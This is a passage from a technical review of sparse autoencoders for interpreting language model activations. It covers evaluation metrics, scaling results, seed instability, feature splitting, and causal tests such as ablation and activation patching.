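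Sparse probing tests whether single latents, or small groups of them, track properties researchers already know about. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no tasks on subjects such as sentiment and language. For each task, they trained a probe, a small classifier, on every latent separately and recorded the best result. This takes little compute, but it relies on researchers guessing correctly which features a model should contain.

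In targeted editing, an experimenter changes the latents associated with one attribute and checks whether only that attribute changes in the model's output. For example, the experimenter might try to change the country, but not the language, that the model associates with a city. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that if the experimenter changes the latents from f to f′ and feeds the decoder's output back into the model, the edit also introduces the SAE's reconstruction error. Adding only the difference, W_dec(f′ − f), to the original activation avoids this.

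Researchers also measure reconstruction by replacing the activations with the SAE's version and checking how much worse the model predicts the next token. A common scale sets 0% at the loss when the activations are all zero and 100% at the original loss. Gao and colleagues warn that scores on this scale run very high, because zeroing a layer's activations raises the loss enormously. Their SAE for GPT-4 scores 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with its reconstructions predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

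Better reconstruction at a given sparsity is not always an improvement. Gao and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one latent active, by keeping a separate latent for every possible activation. Its explanations would be as short as possible, but they would not show what different inputs have in common.

### From reconstructing to computing

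An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network but not how the network computed them. A transcoder approximates the computation itself. Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons called an MLP, and a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input through a sparse set of latents. Its equations are the same as an SAE's, except that training compares the decoder's result with the MLP's output rather than with the original input. McDougall and colleagues explain that holding the model's attention patterns fixed turns the direct connections between the latents of two transcoders into simple weighted sums, which makes it easier to trace how one latent affects another. A skip transcoder adds a linear term, W_skip x, so that its latents don't have to reproduce the linear parts of the computation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes cross-layer transcoders,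 which also predict what each MLP's input contributes to the outputs of all later MLPs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder latents are essentially ordinary neurons.

### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that nobody could interpret. They trained SAEs on eight billion of its activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and examined one with 4,096 in most detail. Larger dictionaries divided features more finely. For example, one had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical writing.

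It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, applied it to GPT-4.

| Model | Latents in the SAE | Dead latents | Quality of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer (2023) | 4,096 | 4% | 79% of the layer's benefit to prediction |
| One-layer transformer (2023) | 131,072 | – | 94.5% of the layer's benefit to prediction |
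| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 1 million | 2% | At least 65% of variance |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 4 million | 35% | At least 65% of variance |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 34 million | 65% | At least 65% of variance |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 16 million | 7% | Predicts like a model with 10% of the computation |

Dead latents, which waste computation, are those that were never active on a large sample of text (100 million examples for the one-layer model and 10 million tokens for the others). Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet were alive. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% could die without preventive measures. They kept most of theirs alive by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training dead latents to predict the error left by the active ones.

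Some of the latents for Claude 3 Sonnet were much more abstract than those for the one-layer model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. The Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although Templeton and colleagues trained the SAE only on text. Another latent in *Scaling Monosemanticity* responds to mistakes in computer code. It is active when the variable name "right" is misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme, but not when the same misspelling is in an English sentence. It also responds to division by zero. In a random sample of latents, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so most of them did not simply reproduce single neurons.

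All these dictionaries leave part of the activations unexplained, and enlarging them reduces that part only slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 SAEs. With 128 active latents, it gives an unexplained share of about 28% for a million latents and 23% for 16 million. Under the formula, this share would stay above about 18% however many latents were added. They had not expected such a limit, and suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise or other structure that a sparse dictionary can't capture. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

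### Open collections

Outside researchers could not inspect Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4, so much of the later work has used open models. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 in December. It includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries have between about 16,000 and one million latents, with a target of 10 to 150 active per token. McDougall and colleagues found that wider SAEs and those with more active latents reconstructed activations better, with no significant effect on how well a model could describe the latents. Latents that were active more often were slightly harder to describe.

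*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Chinese Qwen models, provides dictionaries for every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. Each dictionary has between about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, with 50 or 100 active at a time, and almost all the dictionaries have a negligible number of dead latents. In the 27-billion-parameter model, each token's activation in a layer consists of 5,120 numbers, and the 50-latent setting describes it with 50 of about 80,000 latents.

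*REINS-SAE*, a smaller release from 2026, includes SAEs for every layer of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Each SAE has 20,480 latents, eight times the number of dimensions in the activation. This is half the ratio that *Qwen-Scope* uses for most of its models.

Interest has also moved away from designing new kinds of SAE. McDougall and colleagues write that they are more excited about using existing SAEs to trace computations and debug strange behaviour in models.

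## Are the features found in the network real, or made by the method?

A sparse autoencoder would produce a dictionary of thousands of latents even from activations that contained no features, and a language model would still write a description of each one. So a readable latent may correspond to something the network has learned, to a regularity in the text that the network only passes along, or to an accident of one autoencoder training run.

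### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. Then they trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, to match the data. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

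When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, the most common features were active about 6% of the time and the rarest about three times in a million. All four types then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. In a real network, only the variance explained could be measured, because the true features are unknown.

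Part of the difficulty may come from crowding. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 typically cause a false reading of about 0.45 on each inactive feature. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would read above 1 by chance, twice as many as are truly active. An encoder that reads each latent with a single projection would be prone to these errors even if it had all the right directions. The same calculation gives only about five false alarms for SAEs the size of those Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real model, with 160 of 73,728 features active in a layer of 2,304 dimensions. But crowding can't be the whole explanation, because the TopK SAE recovered nearly all the features from equally crowded data when they were equally common. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest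 to the true directions.

### Freezing parts at random

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations with some parts fixed at random values. If the usual scores reflect how well an SAE has found a model's features, these SAEs should score much worse than ordinary ones.

In the Frozen Decoder version, each latent keeps a fixed random direction, and the encoder can learn when to use it. In the Frozen Encoder version, a random projection determines which text activates each latent, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and what the latent adds to the reconstruction. The Soft-Frozen Decoder version lets directions move, but keeps their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or higher. An ordinary training run motivated this last version. After 5% of training, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its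 directions had barely moved.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google:

| SAE | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing with one latent | Targeted editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

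The paper's headline comparison uses the best handicapped SAE on each measure. These score 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but no single handicapped SAE comes close on all three. Across three layers of two models, with three seeds each, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

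Still, the gaps between trained SAEs and those with random parts are small, and for probing the reason is fairly clear. The test picks the latent that best predicts a concept, and among 73,728 latents some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. Even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 on a later layer of Gemma and 0.53 on Llama 3 8B, which leaves almost no room for SAEs with random parts to score lower.

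The interpretability result is weaker evidence than it looks. The score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder version has a fully trained encoder. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within reach of any starting point, so this version's latents cannot line up closely with true features. But their directions aren't very random either. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a perpendicular direction that training favours, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

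Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts that reach from 0.6 to about 0.3. Probing scores then fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68, so those two measures depend little on where the latents point. The Frozen Encoder is the stricter test of interpretability, because what activates its latents is random. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing, but that is still enough to fill a page with convincing examples.

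Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not rejecting SAEs. This seems right, because a high score that a partly random SAE can also get is poor evidence that a trained SAE found real features, but it isn't evidence that the trained SAE's latents are random.

### Latents from an untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network under study instead of the SAE. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all of a model's weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the original embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens where text enters the network. A third version used the weights from before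 training. They trained TopK SAEs on each version and had a language model describe 100 latents per SAE. The language model then judged, from a description, whether the tokens marked in a passage were the right ones.

For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control, which used the trained model but replaced the embedding with fresh random noise each time a token occurred, scored near chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues found for their one-layer transformer.

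A network with fixed random weights still responds consistently to its input. The word "serendipitous" enters as the same vector every time, and the weights transform it the same way, so an SAE can learn a latent that is accurately described as "the word 'serendipitous'". Text is also sparse, since most words are absent from most passages. If an activation x is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse strengths z and new directions. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve this sparse structure and may even strengthen it, but they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

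Heap and colleagues found a difference between the latents of trained and random models when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random ones it stayed low, because most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. They also cite work on chess-playing transformers, where a meaningful pattern such as a knight fork need not be sparse in the input the way a rare word is. In that work, SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

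Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. The description score can't show the difference, because it is higher for latents that are easier to describe, and a latent that responds to a single word is very easy to describe.

### A different dictionary from every run

If an SAE finds features that exist independently of it, retraining it should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. Because the order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, they paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner,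 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one of them were missing from the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents were readable. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The algorithm matched it to a latent in the other SAE that had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer, often non-English, words. So a single run probably misses many interpretable latents that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the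 features a model truly uses.

That conclusion may be too strong, because a latent can fail to reappear without being meaningless. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared almost every time and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for the stable ones, and 39% of their descriptions mentioned substrings, against 11% for the stable group. Removing unstable latents also damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity.

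Taken together, though, the unstable directions occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not noise. Directions can share a region without matching one another. For example, the direction midway between three perpendicular axes lies in the space they span, but its similarity to each axis is only 0.58, too low to count as a match. An SAE can describe such a region with many different sets of axes, and the seed may determine which set it learns. If so, the region is real, but its division into individually named latents is arbitrary.

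Gerasimov and colleagues addressed part of the problem by pooling the latents of several SAEs, keeping those that reappeared most often, and briefly training the resulting SAE. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its contents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) challenges the hope that SAEs would find canonical units, a unique and complete list of features that don't break down further. It tests completeness by stitching, which means moving latents from a large SAE into a small one. Some of these latents replace similar ones that the small SAE already has. Others improve the small SAE's performance, so they must carry information it lacked.

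Leask trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first to test whether its latents break down further. This meta-SAE often expressed a latent as a combination of latents from a smaller SAE. For example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge might be a sum of directions for bridges and for San Francisco. These results are evidence against any one SAE giving the complete list of features, but they don't rule out that such a list exists.

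The best-known effect of size is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace a general one. Suppose an SAE has only two latents for pets. It does best with one direction for "pet and dog" and another for "pet and cat", because either animal then needs only one active latent. Neither latent is active for pets in general. Absorption, described earlier, is a milder form of splitting. Paulo and Belrose mention a latent for words starting with L that is inactive for "lion", which has its own latent.

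Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, examined one such case in SAEs of different sizes. The table shows how often the latent that best represents "starts with a" was active on words with four different beginnings.

| Latents in the SAE | ab- | ah- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

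In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active on most of those words in place of the general "a" latent. Each of their directions had a component along the general "a" direction. In the largest SAE, the general latent was again active on nearly all the words, and the narrower latents were also present.

Peng and colleagues had predicted this return, but size may not be the main cause. Their smaller SAEs could also activate at most 32 latents at once, instead of 128. When they raised the limit to match, the dip disappeared. If an SAE can activate "starts with a" and "starts with ab" together, there is less pressure to merge them.

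### The case for atomic features

The "a" example is part of a broader argument by Peng and colleagues that SAEs can vary a great deal and still be recovering a fixed set of features. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions with positive strengths, and that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. If two different sets of K features gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2K directions that cancels. Ruling this out means that each activation can come from only one combination of features. The three directions in a plane from the earlier example meet this condition when K is 1 but not when K is 2, because all three add up to zero.

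The uniqueness theorem also requires the inputs to include every combination of K features, in a sufficient variety of strengths. No other dictionary can then describe the same activations exactly with fewer than K active features. Any dictionary with fewer directions needs at least twice as many active features on some input. A dictionary that matches the original in both the number of directions and the number of active features must be the original with its entries reordered.

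Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree" to save a word. But describing a tree standing alone would then take two words, something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree", instead of one. The new vocabulary would also be no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk".

The theorem is conditional, and Peng and colleagues say that it does not prove such features exist. Its conclusion is so strong that one could take it as a reason to doubt the assumptions. The assumption that every combination of features occurs is especially hard to meet, since no text mentions a golden retriever without mentioning a dog. A separate theorem covers one such hierarchy, in which each parent feature has two children. It guarantees latents that are active on the right texts, but their directions may not be exact.

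Real SAEs are smaller than the presumed number of features and learn from particular data. The recovery principle covers this situation. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features less common than the m-th. An SAE with m latents recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer features qualify. The guarantee is weak, however. If frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of m, so a dictionary 32 times as large guarantees fewer than six times as many. (In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share.) The principle also assumes that the SAE has the right K and reconstructs activations nearly as well as any dictionary of its size could.

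The theory implies that common features will reappear in larger SAEs and in SAEs trained on other data. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one from Nvidia's Nemotron family. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, for uses such as search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. Of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had matches in all five larger SAEs.

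SAEs trained on different data sets shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero. Similarity between the data sets is therefore probably not the only reason the SAEs overlap. A stricter comparison would use an embedding model with random weights, since Heap and colleagues' results suggest that common words might produce stable latents there too.

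### Where the disagreement comes from

The figures of 70% and 30% come from dictionaries of very different sizes, so they don't necessarily conflict. Peng and colleagues also retrained some of their Gemini SAEs with new seeds. The table lists those results with the other experiments on seeds, all of which required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Model | Latents | Share with a match under another seed | Source |
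|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini embeddings | 512 | 92% | Peng and colleagues |
| Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 87% | Peng and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 54% | Peng and colleagues |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |

At 32,768 latents, the defenders of atomic features found that 54% matched and the sceptics found 42%, using a stricter criterion that also required the encoder weights to match. The models differ, so we can't conclude from the table alone that size lowers agreement, but agreement also fell with size within each group's own experiments. The number of matching latents still rose, from 3,564 to 17,856 between the two larger Gemini SAEs. We would expect this from the recovery principle if larger SAEs contain more common features but the number of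 uncommon ones grows even faster.

The amount of training data most affects the latents that vary between training runs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs, the share of latents that matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction quality came close to the reference's with much less data, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents have stabilized. Too little data doesn't fully explain the differences between runs. Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on 8 billion tokens, and although longer training increased the overlap between runs, it was still only 42%.

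An SAE that allows too few active latents merges general features with specific ones, as in the "a" example, while one that allows too many lets in weak latents. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between seeds as they raised the number of active latents. When Peng and colleagues raised it from 32 to 128 in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents, the share of latents that persisted in all larger SAEs fell from 73% to 59%.

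Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a related effect within single SAEs. They paraphrased texts and checked whether the latents active on the original stayed active. For rare latents in GPT-2, the share that stayed active fell from 65% with 32 active latents to 50% with 128, while dictionary size made almost no difference. Rare latents tend to be just above the activation cut-off, so a small change in wording can push them below it. The recovery principle requires the correct K, which nobody knows for a real model.

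Even the correct K isn't enough. The SAEs trained on the artificial data had the right L0 and room for every feature, but most of them still failed. The recovery principle could still hold, because it covers only SAEs that reconstruct about as well as possible, and these left 29% of the variance unexplained. The theorem also allows any rule for choosing a dictionary's active features, however complicated, while an SAE's encoder has only one projection per latent. Ordinary training may not produce the nearly ideal dictionary that the principle describes.

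The kind of model may matter as well. An embedding summarises a finished text, whereas a layer inside a language model holds what later layers need to predict the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing such layers next, but so far their 70% figure is evidence only about embeddings.

Both sides agree that common features are much easier to recover than rare ones. A latent that is often active and reappears under other seeds, sizes and data sets is unlikely to be an accident of training. A rare latent from a single large SAE deserves much less trust, however good its description. This is a problem because finding rare features is the main reason to build large SAEs. A reproducible latent may still not matter to the model, since a latent for the word "lion" would probably reappear in every SAE trained on a network with random weights.

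## Does the model use the features that are found?

A latent that is active whenever a text mentions lions is correlated with lions. It is a stronger claim that changing the latent changes what the model writes, and stronger still that the model uses the latent to produce text about lions when no one intervenes. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same distinction for sentiment. A latent may predict sentiment, help someone steer it, or represent it in the model's own computation, and each of these claims needs its own test.

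A network with two hidden units shows how a latent can go with a property that the network never reads from it. Both units copy a property X of the input, so h₁ = X and h₂ = X, and the output is simply h₂. The first unit tracks X perfectly and predicts the output perfectly. A probe fitted to h₁ implies that raising h₁ by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the true effect is 0, because nothing downstream reads h₁. The example comes from Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*

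More data would not help. The rules "output = h₁" and "output = h₂" agree on every input, so telling which one the network follows requires setting the two units to different values. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves activations in a direction in which they never vary on the observed text, the observations alone are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. This limit applies to every score that ranks latents by how their activity is associated with the model's behaviour.

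### Changing a latent and measuring the effect

Let h be the activation at some layer, and let F(h) be a number that the later layers compute from it, such as the log-probability of an answer. A latent with direction d has strength z on this input. If an experimenter changes its strength to z′, the effect on the output is

F(h + (z′ − z)d) − F(h)

Ablation sets z′ to zero or to the latent's average. Activation patching takes z′ from a run on another input. For example, the experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is", sets one latent to the value it has on "The capital of Italy is", and measures how far the model's output shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome". This shift is the latent's indirect effect, the part of the effect of swapping the inputs that passes through that latent. In steering, the experimenter chooses z′, often well above any value the latent takes on ordinary text.

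Testing thousands of latents this way takes a separate run for each. A cheaper estimate uses the gradient ∇F(h), which records how fast the output changes with each number in h:

effect ≈ (z′ − z) d · ∇F(h)

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient, and the same gradient serves for every latent at that layer.

Guo and colleagues compared this gradient estimate with a linear probe on four language models, using one SAE layer in each and eleven simple tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. Among ablations that changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because it used only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents active only on earlier tokens, and these predictions were counted as wrong.

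The choice of method also affects which latents a researcher would pick. The gradient gave the top rank to the latent with the strongest steering effect in 16 of 28 comparisons. The importance score that had produced the list of candidates did so in three, and the size of the probe's weight in one. In an example that Guo and colleagues picked afterwards as an illustration, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent with the best importance score barely changed this, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. However, when they steered at five times a latent's highest observed activation, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half for most latents.

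Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, found a similarly weak link between overlap and effect. They compared the latents active when a model answers a question directly with those active when it answers after writing out its reasoning, then ablated the latents common to both. Across five models, above-median similarity between the two sets made an above-median ablation effect only 8% more likely. Ablating the shared latents still had a much larger effect than ablating the same number of random ones, so overlap is a reasonable way to find candidates but a weak predictor of how much they contribute.

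### Backups

Ablation can miss a latent that the model does use. Suppose the output of the two-unit network is now the larger of h₁ and h₂, and both equal 1. Setting either unit alone to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Someone who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that the network uses neither.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such redundancy in the simplest kind of latent, which responds to a single word and its variants. They set each latent to zero wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's logit for that word (its raw score before conversion to a probability). In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE, the logit fell significantly more than it did when they zeroed comparable latents of other kinds.

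Most of these effects were small. Ablating a latent for an ordinary noun lowered the word's logit by 0.06 on average, which by itself would cut the word's odds by about 6%. For numbers, the average drop was 0.52, which would cut the odds by about 41%. Effects were 13 to 30 times larger in late layers than in early ones. This may partly reflect the measure, since a latent that is active on "lion" could strongly affect how a sentence about a lion continues without making "lion" likely to come next.

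The results depended on which SAE the researchers used. In Gemma 3 1B, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with Google's Gemma Scope SAEs and in 18 of 25 with BatchTopK SAEs that other researchers had trained on the same model. So a failed ablation may reflect how the SAE divides up the activations rather than how the model works.

To test whether other latents compensate for an ablated one, Cho and colleagues read a prediction directly from the ablated layer and checked whether the word ranked no worse than twice its original position. The word met this criterion for 98% of latents in Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 62% to 71% in Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models. They infer that other latents compensate in Llama Scope. That is plausible, but ablating a latent that contributed little would give the same result. The difference may also come from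 the models, because the study used Llama Scope only on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model, and the other SAEs only on Gemma and GPT-2.

### A patch that succeeds by the wrong route

An intervention can also change the output through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example in which a layer holds three numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the output is h₂ + h₃.

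| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input B, patched from A along (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first number differs between the inputs, but the network doesn't use it. The second could change the output, but it is zero for both inputs. The network computes its decision from the third.

Now an experimenter patches B along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. A differs from B by 2 along h₁, and projecting that difference onto the diagonal gives (1, 1, 0). The patch therefore uses the difference in h₁, which the rest of the model ignores, to change h₂, which is normally dormant. The output becomes exactly what it was for A, although h₃ has not changed. The patch is a complete success by the usual standard, even though it identifies the wrong mechanism.

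Makelov and colleagues propose detecting the illusion by splitting the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, then patching along the first part alone. In the example, this first part is h₂, which is the same for A and B, so the effect disappears. They also suggest comparing how much each part varies across inputs, since a dormant part hardly varies.

The illusion occurs in real language models too. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a case from Makelov and colleagues in which a model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Patching one direction in an MLP layer cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Patching the *whole* layer had a small effect in the opposite direction (−8% on the same measure). If the layer normally carried this information, patching all of it should have had a large effect. Checking for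 unnaturally large activations won't catch the problem, because the edit along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two activations.

Wu and colleagues have replied that such effects can still be meaningful. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't claim that SAE latents generally behave this way, but the example shows why a successful patching or steering experiment is not enough to establish that the model itself uses a latent to reach its decision.

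### Latents that are never active

A much simpler check is whether a latent is active at all when its supposed feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, ran this check on a tiny network like those in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network had to store 32 known features in eight dimensions, and it kept 22. Bal trained a good SAE, with four active latents per input, and a deliberately poor one, with 13, then matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the most similar direction. Bal then presented each feature alone 500 times and counted a latent that was never active as causally inert, since ablating a latent that is already at zero changes nothing.

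| Test | Matched latents | Inert |
|---|---|---|
| Poor SAE, first run | 22, at any similarity | 17 (77%) |
| Good SAE, first run | 22, similarity at least 0.9 | 2 (9%) |
| Poor SAE, rerun | 18, similarity at least 0.9 | 3 (17%) |
| Good SAE, rerun | 22, similarity at least 0.9 | 2 (9%) |
| GPT-2 | 7, similarity at least 0.5 | 1 (14%) |

The paper's abstract wrongly gives 77% as the share of inert latents among those that passed a similarity threshold of 0.9. Only one of the 17 inert latents passed that threshold. When Bal retrained both SAEs under stricter controls on the computation, 18 of the poor SAE's matches passed, and three of those were inert. The 77% figure is therefore best read as a warning about poor matches in one bad SAE.

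The 9% is more interesting because the good SAE's inert latents matched their features almost perfectly, with similarities above 0.999. The tiny network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions along one axis. The SAE learned a single latent for each such axis, and because a latent can't be negative, it was active for only one feature of the pair. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the similarity, as is common, so it counted the latent as a match for both features. A rule that kept the sign would have rejected the match with the feature that never activated the latent.

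These latents could still steer the network's output. When Bal forced one of them to a negative value, which it never takes on its own, the output for the missing feature rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. The network does use that direction, but the latent's activity doesn't reveal this, so the latent can be used to steer the feature but not to monitor it.

The evidence from a real model is limited. Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts, from astronomy to beekeeping, and looked for matching latents in a public SAE for one layer of GPT-2. Only seven concepts had a match, even after the threshold was lowered to 0.5, so the 14% represents a single latent. The results on the tiny network come from one training run per SAE in each version of the test, and the features in those tests always appeared alone.

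### What the reconstruction leaves out

All these tests concern what the SAE found. An activation is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and an error, and the model's decision may depend partly on the error. Careful interventions leave the error in place, so if it contains some of the information about lions, the model can still use that information after ablating every lion latent.

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) tested how much the error matters by replacing the activations of Llama 3 8B with reconstructions at eight layers, one layer at a time. The table shows five of these layers. The original model's loss was 5.29 bits per token, and guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a loss of 16.97 bits.

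| Layer replaced | Same top choice as the original | Loss with the reconstruction | Lowest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.72 bits | 26.29 bits |
| 12 | 14.7% | 12.13 bits | 19.32 bits |
| 16 | 18.1% | 10.72 bits | 17.05 bits |
| 20 | 36.2% | 8.73 bits | 12.52 bits |
| 30 | 67.0% | 6.21 bits | 7.17 bits |

At layer 4, the reconstruction destroys nearly all the information the model needs. Early reconstructions are less accurate, and later layers amplify their errors. The effect varied much less between layers in GPT-2, so this pattern isn't universal. The damage may also be greater than these SAEs would normally cause, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 strongest latents on each token, whether or not the SAE had been trained that way.

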